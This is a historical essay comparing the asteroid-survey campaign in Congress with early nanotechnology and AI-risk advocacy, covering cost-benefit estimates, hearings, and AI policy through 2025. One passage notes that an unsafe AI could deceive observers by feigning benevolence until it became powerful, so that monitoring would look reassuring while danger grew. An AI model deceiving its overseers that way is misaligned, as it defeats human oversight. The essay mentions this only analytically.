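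The two explanations also overlap, since Drexler's assemblers were a large part of what the Extropians discussed. Yudkowsky could have picked up Foresight's ideas on the list rather than from the institute. In the plan he gave 1984 as the publication date of *Engines of Creation*, two years too early, so he was probably working from memory.

### What Yudkowsky left out

Yudkowsky rejected Foresight's practice of charging for membership. He thought paid memberships had made sense when groups such as Foresight and the Extropy Institute needed to pay for a newsletter, but that websites and free mailing lists had made them unnecessary. He also thought no reasonable fee could pay for a project to change the world, and preferred to find one donor rich enough that the Singularity Institute would not have to worry about money. By 2001 he had nevertheless joined the supporters' programme at Foresight.

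The larger difference was in how the two groups treated the public. Foresight had published popular books, courted journalists and sent people to testify before Congress. Yudkowsky wanted to recruit programmers and wealthy people in Silicon Valley first, and to approach the general public only if he had to. In the safest future he could imagine, companies that rented out supercomputers would either believe in the project or ignore it, politicians would not interfere, and people who feared technology would be worrying about something else. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought somebody else would spread the idea of the Singularity if his group kept quiet about it.

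## How early writing on existential risk used the asteroid example

The astronomers' campaign had much less visible influence on the AI organizers than Foresight did. Yudkowsky used Foresight's accounts to plan his budget, but no known document shows anyone at the Singularity Institute studying how the astronomers got their survey. The organizers encountered the asteroid example mostly in papers and books that covered many kinds of catastrophe.

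A writer could use the asteroid example to show that sensible people take a rare catastrophe seriously, or to judge how much to spend on preventing one. It could also have served as a model for listing dangerous AI projects, setting a target and reporting progress each year.

### Bostrom's ranking of catastrophes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, ranked eleven causes of sudden human extinction roughly by how probable he thought they were. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental gray goo sixth. An asteroid or comet impact came tenth, just above runaway global warming. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no separate probabilities.

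The low rank for impacts follows from the astronomers' work. Bostrom cited the published chapter by Morrison and colleagues and wrote that an object at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. (The astronomers had given that interval for slightly larger objects.) At that rate, the chance of an impact in the next two centuries is about 0.04%. Extinction would probably take an object 3 to 10 km across, which is rarer. Yet Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, so on his estimate almost all of the danger came from other sources, mainly human technology.

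Impacts were still useful to his argument as an exception. Small meteors hit often enough to help scientists estimate how often large ones do, but he noted that most of the serious existential risks have no milder version to learn from. People had learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which is impossible with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

Bostrom wrote little about remedies for impacts. He thought some of the "lesser existential risks" would be fairly cheap to counter, and his first example was mapping near-Earth objects, which he said could use more funding, though he named no amount. He also wrote that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous objects. That was true of the smaller ones but out of date for those over 1 km, since Morrison had announced in 2000 that the survey of these larger objects was about half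 complete.

His proposals for nanotechnology and AI were very different from a telescope survey. He wanted countries to limit the use of assemblers until defences were ready, monitor each other thoroughly and, as a last resort, use force against any country that refused to take part. He also wanted people to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences against replicators would come before the replicators. He thought superintelligence should come early because it could help with the other dangers. Yudkowsky had made a similar case for speed in his plan of January 2000.

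Bostrom had closer links to Foresight than to the astronomers. He presented an earlier version of the paper to a special interest group at Foresight's April 2001 gathering in Palo Alto, and thanked the audience in his acknowledgements. This may have been the group on the Singularity that Yudkowsky had invited Foresight's readers to. Bostrom also thanked Freitas, Joy, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, and Pat Parker, who had been at the Monterey workshop. He cited the Foresight Guidelines on preventing gray goo, and a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for the story of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. He took facts from the astronomers who had campaigned for the survey, but he thanked none of them and did not discuss how their campaign had succeeded.

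### Posner's price for an asteroid

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who also wrote on economics, made the fullest use of asteroids as a yardstick for spending. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* came out in November 2004, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, repeats his calculation. Posner valued a human life at $2 million and considered an impact that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000. The expected loss per year is then

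1,500,000,000 × $2,000,000 × 1/250,000 = $12 billion.

On Posner's numbers, removing the risk entirely would be worth $12 billion. Shortly before the book appeared, NASA had spent about $3.5 million a year on its searches, less than a three-thousandth of that sum. A search alone can't remove the risk, so this doesn't mean NASA should have spent the full $12 billion. But the search would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by as little as 0.03%.

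The result also depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. Reason magazine reported a talk in which Posner used $7 million per victim for a hypothetical bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. At that value, the expected loss from asteroids would be $42 billion a year. He may have chosen a lower figure for asteroids because most of the victims would live in poorer countries. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) found that Posner applied his method unevenly and relied on a separate argument for each danger.

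Parson also explained that the method suits asteroids best because, of the four risks Posner analysed in detail, only impacts have odds that anyone can estimate objectively. The others were climate change, bioterrorism and a particle-accelerator accident that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. For the accelerator accident, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated upper limits on the yearly risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on its assumptions. This ten-million-fold range is so wide that a cost-benefit analysis based on it could be used to justify almost any budget.

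Posner left superintelligent machines and omnivorous replicators out of this analysis because he thought they would require decades more scientific work. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes his worry that robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", but the remedies the review lists are more money for NASA's asteroid work and a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments. In *Catastrophe*, a favourable review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that AI got so little attention.

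In 2013 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, returned to the book. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* noted that Posner had discussed the subject at some length and had suggested that slowing down technology might be the right response. He seemed to have reached his views independently, with Kurzweil as his only apparent source on AI, so his book is poor evidence of what the AI organizers took from the astronomers.

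Researchers concerned with AI did later use asteroid defence as a yardstick. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses spending on asteroid defence to estimate the cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01%. But AI Impacts puts the chance of an object more than 10 km across hitting the Earth in a given century at only 0.0001%. Even a perfect defence against such objects would achieve just a hundredth of that reduction over a century, so the estimate has to assume that much larger reductions would cost a similar amount per unit.

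### The Lifeboat Foundation's shields

The entrepreneur Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that planned a separate "shield" against each of many dangers. It launched NanoShield and three other programmes in August 2006 and announced eleven more, including AsteroidShield, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). Late that year it was still planning an AI programme, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*. The foundation shared people with both institutes concerned about new technology. Its international evangelist, Philippe Van Nedervelde, had helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, and its director of long-term strategy, Michael Vassar, later became president of the Singularity Institute.

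In *AsteroidShield*, Globus retold the history of the Spaceguard Survey and recommended telescopes in space. He also supported a B612 Foundation proposal to pull an asteroid off course with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft. But he wanted more effort to go into finding asteroids than deflecting them, because he shared Sagan's fear that someone could misuse deflection technology. He was less reliable on the danger, claiming that asteroid 1989 FC would have killed most of humanity if it had arrived six hours later. The aerospace engineers who publicized the asteroid had expected millions of deaths at most.

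The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) asked for donations towards a study by Freitas on whether the danger from nanotechnology was real. He had preliminary evidence that the chemistry needed to build diamond replicators might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures for microscopic replicators to threaten humanity.

In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov support a different remedy, the work on Friendly AI, and write that nobody knows enough to assign probabilities to the dangers. They use the Singularity Institute's present name, so they wrote the text in 2013 or later and it can't show what Lifeboat thought in 2006. They also suggest questioning advanced AIs often for signs of self-awareness, which is the closest they come to a survey, but their stated reason is to avoid being cruel to the machines.

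The Lifeboat Foundation now lists AIShield directly above AsteroidShield because its list is roughly alphabetical. These shields are mostly documents. Cliffipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* puts total donations to the foundation at just over $500,000, about what NASA spent on asteroid searches every two months in the early 2000s.

### No AI survey before 2010

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. It has chapters on impacts, nanotechnology and AI. Yudkowsky wrote one on AI and another on the biases that distort how people judge such risks. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, remarked that people don't usually think of an asteroid strike as an environmental disaster, although a large one would probably change the climate abruptly. Yudkowsky almost certainly knew the asteroid example by then, since it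 was in the same book as his own chapters.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues still made little use of the asteroid example in 2010. Their paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* set out the Singularity Institute's case without mentioning asteroids. They wanted research on AIs that keep stable goals while modifying themselves, on software copies of human brains, on mathematical models of AI risk, and on better forecasting and international cooperation. For help with cost-benefit analysis, they recommended a 2007 article by Jason Matheny that used preventing asteroid impacts as its worked example.

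| Work | Does it cite asteroids as a danger worth acting on? | Does it use them to judge spending? | Does it copy the survey for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Only by calling the search cheap | No |
| Posner's *Catastrophe* | Yes | Yes, with figures | No |
| Globus | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | No | Only by recommending Matheny | No |

None of these writers proposed an AI counterpart to the Spaceguard Survey, though someone less prominent may have done so. A counterpart might have listed every project trying to build a seed AI, or every computer above a certain size, and set a deadline for inspecting 90% of them. Hibbard came closest in 2003, when he called for an agency to monitor AI development, but he took his examples from cars, pollution and nuclear power. The Singularity Institute had a reason not to want such a list, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues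 suspected that powerful AI would depend more on new software ideas than on hardware, and a survey could not find those ideas in advance.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An asteroid does not respond to being watched, so once astronomers have worked out its orbit, it stays on their list. An AI developer who learns that officials are counting projects can hide the work or move it abroad, as Yudkowsky had once planned to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI could itself also deceive observers by pretending to be benevolent until it became powerful. A survey of AI projects could therefore show steady progress while the danger grew.

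Asteroids also differ from AI in that nobody profits from creating the threat. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Globus liked the idea of mining a threatening asteroid for its metals, but the mining would remove the danger.

The 90% target also requires an estimate of the total. Astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids existed before they had found them all, and that number hardly changes from one century to the next. The number of AI projects can change in a month, and finding 90% of them would provide little safety if one of the rest were enough to cause a catastrophe. A single undetected asteroid could also cause a catastrophe, but it most likely won't hit the Earth.

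The asteroid analogy is more useful as an argument about who should pay for protection. Bostrom pointed out that protection from existential risk is a global public good: every country benefits no matter which one provides it. Each country can therefore leave the cost to others, whether the danger is an asteroid or an AI. The analogy also counters the view that a danger deserves no public money until it has killed somebody. It does not help estimate the size of the risk from AI, which was what sceptics mainly disputed.

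In 2025 the economist Charles Jones argued that the United States should spend a substantial share of its national income on reducing existential risk from AI. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested his argument against what governments pay to prevent asteroid impacts. She estimated that about $3 billion of American spending had lowered the chance of a devastating impact on the United States by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Her calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population, but leaving such asteroids out raises the figure only to about $1.2 million. Spending was this low even though just 9% of Americans polled in 2023 thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Chevalier expected AI to be a harder case because engineers understand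 much better how to deflect an asteroid than how to reduce the risk from AI, and because countries can make money from AI while others pay for safety. She noted that Congress and the president had maintained asteroid-defence spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

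## Why the asteroid effort reached government faster

The asteroid campaign clearly did better than the nanotechnology and AI campaigns at getting money and a legal target. Its lead in getting a hearing or an official study is much smaller, and on some ways of counting there is none. The table shows when each campaign reached each step and how many years that took. The count starts in 1980 for asteroids, when NASA's advisers proposed looking into them, with the founding of the Foresight Institute for nanotechnology, and with the founding of the Singularity Institute for AI.

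| Rung | Asteroids | Replicators | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1993 (13 years) | 2003 (17 years) | 2003 as a side issue (3 years); 2023 in its own right (23 years) |
| Commissioned study | 1990 (10 years) | 2003 (17 years) | 2003 within the nanotechnology study (3 years); 2023 in its own right (23 years) |
| Funded programme | 1998 (18 years) | None | 2023 (23 years) |
| Numerical target in law | 2005 (25 years) | None | None by the end of 2025 |

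AI has two sets of dates because Brad Sherman's amendment brought AI into the nanotechnology debate. No known document shows that the Singularity Institute asked him for the amendment.

The replicator hearing could also be dated earlier, to June 1999, when Merkle attached the draft Foresight Guidelines to his testimony. That was 13 years after Foresight's founding, which would equal the astronomers' time. Drexler had appeared before a Senate subcommittee after only six years, but he talked about clean manufacturing. Foresight's people therefore reached a hearing sooner than the astronomers did but took longer to get the danger onto the agenda.

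### Where to start the clock

How long the astronomers took to reach government depends heavily on the starting date. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) dates the first major search for near-Earth objects to 1973, but a search is not a campaign. Chapman writes that almost nobody outside a small group of scientists knew about the hazard until 1989, the year Morrison briefed House staff.

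| Start of the count | Study | Hearing | Programme | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, first major search | 17 years | 20 years | 25 years | 32 years |
| 1980, proposal by NASA's advisers | 10 years | 13 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 1989, briefing of House staff | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years | 16 years |

The astronomers look very quick if we count from 1989, but if we count from when they approached Congress, we should do the same for Foresight. The aerospace engineers approved their asteroid paper in April 1990, and the House asked for its two workshops five months later. Peterson asked for a review of molecular manufacturing in April 2003, and Congress ordered two studies eight months later. Congress was about equally willing to order a study in both cases, although Peterson didn't get the one she wanted.

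The two efforts differed more in what happened afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* calls each nanotechnology study a "one-time study", and neither led to a programme on replicators. Congress passed further laws on asteroids in 2005, 2008, 2017 and 2022. The 2022 law requires NASA to report every year until it has catalogued 90% of the objects of 140 metres or more, according to the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

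The astronomers won a legal target, the highest level of government commitment they reached, but it did not guarantee results. In the same 2022 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress found that NASA had missed the 2020 deadline. The astronomers did finish a different survey, which Congress had never put into law.

### Good evidence and a long delay

Astronomers could calculate how often large impacts happen, but nobody could make a similar calculation for the risks from replicators or AI. This difference is the most obvious reason the astronomers succeeded, and it must be part of the explanation. Smalley could tell the government that replicators were impossible, while the officials who refused to pay for telescopes could argue only about priorities and budgets.

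Evidence cannot explain the timing, though. Chapman writes that the impact statistics were robust by 1990 and not very different from preliminary assessments decades earlier. The astronomers Ralph Baldwin, in 1949, and Ernst Öpik, in 1957, had described the danger, and no government acted.

Better evidence did not bring money in the 1990s either. In 1992 NASA invited proposals to improve the existing searches, with a reported $1.5 million available, but by the time it awarded the grants in 1993 the sum had shrunk to less than $500,000. It printed very few copies of the two workshop reports and issued no press releases. Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, could turn the astronomers down without disputing their numbers, because he thought work on the hazard competed with the basic research he preferred to fund.

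Australia is another example of this. It had the same evidence as the United States, but its search programme closed in 1996 and did not reopen, despite pressure from abroad. The United States doubled its spending two years later. The Australian programme had covered southern skies that American telescopes could not see, and had done much of the unrewarding work of tracking new asteroids so that they were not lost.

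Morrison told the House subcommittee in 2002 that policymakers did not need precise estimates of how often impacts happen or how much harm they do. In his view, the useful fact was that a telescope survey could show decades ahead whether a large asteroid was on a collision course, whatever the odds. Chapman had made a related argument in 1998 testimony published by the Southwest Research Institute. He said people could do little about many disasters, but they could find out whether a mile-wide asteroid was coming.

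Astronomers had telescopes that could detect asteroids, which may have helped them more than the impact probabilities did. No instrument could show Congress whether a replicator or a seed AI was coming, so a programme on either would have had to begin with research into what to look for.

### Insiders without much money

Morrison and several members of his panel worked for NASA, but they could not make it spend money. Other planetary astronomers competed for the same grants, and many of them thought a search for dangerous objects was not basic research and did not belong in the programme. Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker reported that they had received nothing from NASA in the year they and David Levy discovered the comet that later struck Jupiter, though NASA publicly took credit for the discovery.

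The astronomers' standing was more useful outside NASA. House staff invited Morrison to speak, and the aerospace engineers trusted private estimates from Shoemaker and Helin. To run the studies Congress had ordered, NASA appointed astronomers who already wanted an asteroid survey. Foresight had no similar advantage in 2003, when Congress assigned its nanotechnology studies to the National Research Council.

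The astronomers were also fortunate that the danger they warned about came from space. According to Chapman, neither the Federal Emergency Management Agency nor researchers who study natural disasters took a serious interest in impacts. A disaster agency would have been a more natural choice to handle the problem, but the astronomers had no contacts there.

Gerard O'Neill, Drexler's former employer, had enough standing to get a hearing for space colonies, but his standing could not make them affordable, and he failed. NASA's Ames Research Center and Stanford hosted him and some thirty colleagues for a summer study, and he testified before Congress. But McCray reports that O'Neill put the cost of the first colony at about $30 billion, even with several optimistic assumptions. That is 600 times what Morrison's panel wanted for telescopes.

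### Muehlhauser's account of Drexler's exclusion

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Singularity Institute, later studied why Drexler's field had grown so slowly. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk research. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics and found that the two fields shared three problems.

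Both groups of advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This irritated scientists in the nearest established field, who saw untested ideas getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates then made matters worse by writing dismissively about those scientists, whom they most needed to recruit. Finally, the scientists did "boundary work", the sociological term for policing who counts as a member of a field.

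Muehlhauser's best examples of boundary work come from cryonics. Researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue reportedly changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that this account comes from a cryonicist. He gives no comparable examples involving chemists and Drexler.

Muehlhauser also dates the National Nanotechnology Initiative to President Bush in 2003, but Clinton announced it in January 2000. The mistake affects his argument, because part of his evidence for Drexler's exclusion is the exchange with Smalley in December 2003. The initiative's planners had left assemblers out of its technical goals even before Smalley's first article in 2001. The quarrel may have kept Drexler out, but it came too late to explain why the planners ignored him in the first place.

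The asteroid case casts doubt on the first of Muehlhauser's explanations. Chapman and Morrison published their popular book in 1989, more than two years before any peer-reviewed technical article on the modern hazard, and Chapman considers the book's last chapter a critical influence on the campaign. They also met some boundary work. The organizers of a scientific conference rejected their paper, and *Science* would not send their article for review. But they had published ordinary research on asteroids and craters for years, and they appealed to the conference organizers as colleagues. Popular writing probably does less harm to scientists whose colleagues already know them.

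McCray gives a similar account with a different emphasis. He thinks publicity made Drexler controversial partly because Drexler did no traditional laboratory work. He places Drexler and O'Neill among people who worked largely outside the system that funds most American science, sometimes by choice, to avoid oversight and peer review. On this reading, Drexler needed a laboratory and a record of grants, and politer books would not have helped much.

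The simplest rival explanation is that assemblers might not work. Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about feasibility may entirely account for the field's slow growth, and says he is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour mattered. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), produced two years earlier by his employer, Open Philanthropy, found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider unusual risks and had no quarrel with Drexler, so the advocates' bad manners can't explain its doubts.

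Doubt about feasibility seems the stronger explanation for the lack of money, because an agency has little reason to pay for protection against a machine it doubts can be built. Muehlhauser's account may better explain why the disagreement became so bitter.

### The price of the survey

The astronomers made their request several times at different prices, and little else changed, so the results can be compared.

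| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Six telescopes for $50 million, plus running costs | NASA did not build them |
| 1995 | $24 million over five years | NASA declined |
| 1997 | About $4 million a year | The House committee agreed, but its bill never became law |
| 1998 | About $4 million a year, using upgraded telescopes | NASA doubled its budget to $3 million |
| 2005 | $20 million a year for two years, to find smaller objects | Congress set a target but provided no new money |

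NASA funded only the cheapest version of the asteroid search, and gave it less than many experts thought necessary. But a low price was not enough, because Shoemaker's 1997 request failed even though it asked for no more money than the one that succeeded a year later. By 1998 the Air Force's telescope in New Mexico was already finding asteroids, so NASA could add money to a working project instead of risking it on a new one.

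*Digitizing and Automating Near-Earth Object discovery* (2022) credits digital cameras and automated image processing with meeting the 1 km goal "at very low cost". The campaign's timing therefore depended partly on technology that the astronomers did not control. An equally keen committee in 1980 would have had to pay people to examine photographic plates.

The survey also had a natural end, since NASA could spend a few million dollars a year, find most of the large asteroids and stop. Foresight had nothing comparable to offer. Peterson's feasibility review was cheap and limited, but nobody could say what modest programme should follow if it found the technology feasible. A fast project to build assemblers would have been expensive, and there were no laboratories yet for safety inspectors to visit.

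### An agency for half the problem

NASA was a plausible agency to look for asteroids, since it already funded astronomers who observed them. It was less obvious which agency should stop one. In 2008, a decade after NASA had committed itself to the survey, Congress gave the White House science office two years to recommend an agency to protect the country from an approaching object and deflect it, according to the U.S. Code.

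In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg date NASA's responsibility for defending the planet to 2016. In September 2022 the agency crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos to test one way of changing an asteroid's path.

The search and the defence address the same danger and rely on the same evidence, yet the search became an official job 18 years earlier. Having an agency ready to do the work probably helped the search, but other differences may also explain the gap, because deflection costs more and had an awkward association with nuclear weapons. Some of the delay in defence was also sensible, since a successful search would give engineers decades to prepare.

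No government agency was responsible for replicators. The National Science Foundation funded nanoscale research and the Environmental Protection Agency dealt with pollution, but neither had people who knew how to contain an assembler. Officials who wanted to work on nanotechnology safety could study nanoparticles instead, which was useful and suited existing agencies.

### Patrons in Congress

Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, called Brown "the strongest supporter of Spaceguard within the Congress". Brown had his staff write the 1990 request and was still pressing NASA in 1998, a year before he died. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, then took over the cause and named a bill after Brown. The National Academies later credited three decades of congressional action with prompting NASA to improve its work on planetary defence.

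Brown chaired the House science committee in 1993, but NASA turned down the telescopes, which his committee had no power to fund. He contributed mainly by continuing to ask, and Rohrabacher kept asking after Brown's party lost control of the House.

The nanotechnology warning also had supporters in Congress. Sherman and Chris Bell asked the committee to reserve 5% of the research budget for social and ethical questions. The committee refused, and Sherman called the vote shortsighted, according to a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. But the bill's main purpose was to promote nanotechnology. The House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) describes the session on the technology's dangers as part of work on a bill to authorize up to $350 million for the National Science Foundation's research. Sherman was adding a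 warning to other people's legislation, whereas Brown and Rohrabacher had bills about asteroids.

### Near misses and comets

Visible events helped the astronomers most when someone had a proposal ready. The clearest example is 1989 FC, an asteroid that passed Earth unnoticed in March 1989. NASA traced the House's request for studies to the engineers' paper, and the paper to that asteroid. Public alarm played little part. In early 1993, more than two years after the House made its request, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only 25% of the people he polled had heard of the impact hazard.

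The comet that struck Jupiter in July 1994 was far more spectacular, but it got slower results and didn't bring money quickly. By the time Shoemaker's group delivered its plan, public fascination had faded and Brown's aide Terry Dawson had left. The new Republican majority held no hearings on the plan. Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without the comet, though that is hard to test.

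Although NASA agreed to spend more just after the false alarm of March 1998, it had begun to change its mind earlier. At a meeting in Breckenridge, Colorado, in May 1997, its managers and advisers added "Destiny" to "Origins" as a theme for the agency's exploration, with impacts high on the list. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher decided to do more about near-Earth objects and arranged for a panel to meet in Houston on 17 March. The meeting was already scheduled when the false alarm came six days before it, though the scare may have strengthened Pilcher's position.

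In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. NASA took on responsibility for planetary defence three years later. Several years also passed between the comet impact on Jupiter and the new duty that followed it.

Nanotechnology had no equivalent of the comet, which had shown that large impacts still happen. Crichton's *Prey* drew attention to runaway machines and may have helped bring about the 2003 hearing, but a novel couldn't show that such machines were possible.

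### Industry and the willingness to ask

Asteroid legislation did not require any company to change a product or get a licence, so the opposition came from officials and scientists who wanted the money for something else. According to the House Committee on Science, the Congressional Budget Office found that Rohrabacher's 2005 bill contained no mandates on private companies.

Asteroid advocates had the advantage of no industry to restrain, but in 2003 there was almost no industry building replicators either. Hardly any companies were trying to make assemblers, and Zyvex, the best-known one, supported the Foresight Guidelines. The companies that sold nanoparticles would have lost nothing from a ban on self-copying machines, though they worried that the public might confuse the machines with their products. Even so, Congress did no more than order a study.

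Each group's willingness to ask government for action is easier to connect with how quickly it reached government. Astronomers testified to Congress in 1993, 1997, 1998 and 2002, each time with a goal that members could hold NASA to. Foresight asked less often and wanted several things at once, including faster development. It also distrusted treaties and premature controls. The Singularity Institute hoped politicians would leave it alone.

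In his 2003 critique, Hibbard warned that governments might seize a breakthrough in AI and forbid its discoverers to publish, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. If he was right, avoiding Washington would only have delayed the government's involvement.

Sherman's amendment suggests that someone in Congress might have listened if the institute had tried. But the institute would also have needed something specific to ask for. It had no equivalent of a telescope to propose, and Yudkowsky did not believe an inspector could recognize a safe AI. His reluctance may explain why nobody pressed Congress to follow up in 2004, but it does not explain the lack of an obvious programme to request.

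### Eight causes and too few cases

The table lists the eight causes alongside four decisions. The "means" entries show whether any agency had the people and equipment for the work.

| Proposed cause | Asteroids in 1993: no programme | Asteroids in 1998: programme | Replicators in 2003: study only | AI in 2003: part of a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculable frequency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
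| Standing with the agency | Yes | Yes | Little | None |
| Cheap, limited request | No | Yes | For a review only | None |
| Agency with the means | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Patron in Congress | Brown | Brown, Rohrabacher | Sherman | Sherman |
| Visible event | 1989 FC | Jupiter, false alarm | None | None |
| No industry to restrain | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Nearly |
| Willingness to ask | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

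Comparing the two asteroid columns is the most informative, because both involve the same danger and many of the same people. Calculable odds, standing, a patron and the absence of an industry were already present in 1993, so they were not enough to get a programme. By 1998 the request was cheaper, telescopes were ready and more had happened in the sky. Any of these changes could have made the difference, as could NASA's new strategy or Pilcher himself.

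The other columns can't establish why the asteroid effort reached government faster. Eight causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and this table covers four of them. The cases are not independent, since AI reached Congress in 2003 only as part of the nanotechnology bill. They also aren't a fair sample of small campaigns, because the asteroid effort attracts attention partly because it succeeded, and many other groups with good evidence and a cheap request may have got nothing.

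The most plausible explanation is that calculable evidence and respected advocates kept the asteroid request under consideration, and a low price and working telescopes later got it funded. The evidence is stronger for price and telescopes, because those conditions changed shortly before the funding came.

### AI risk in government from 2023

Twenty years after Sherman's questions, concern about AI risk advanced three steps within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Later that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models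 before release.

Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's staff tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, governments commissioned an international scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

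The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. The thresholds in these laws determine which developers the rules cover. Unlike the 90% target in the asteroid law, they can't be used to measure how much safer AI has become.

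Many of the conditions from 2003 had changed. Members of Congress could try the technology themselves. The people who warned them ran leading companies or had won the highest prizes in computer science, and several publicly asked for regulation. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the subject, as did British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Testing a handful of named models was also a limited job that a new office could start right away.

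AI risk organizers still lacked two of the astronomers' advantages. Nobody could calculate the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI, and by 2023 there was a large and fast-growing industry to restrain. Governments funded work on the danger anyway, so neither advantage is necessary for winning government funding, though the asteroid case alone would suggest that both are.

Industry may matter more for what happens next. The companies made their promises before any binding American rules existed, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill that several of the largest developers had opposed. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name,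 renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Party control also changed during the asteroid campaign, in 1995, but Chapman saw no notable partisan differences over the effort, and no company had a product to defend.
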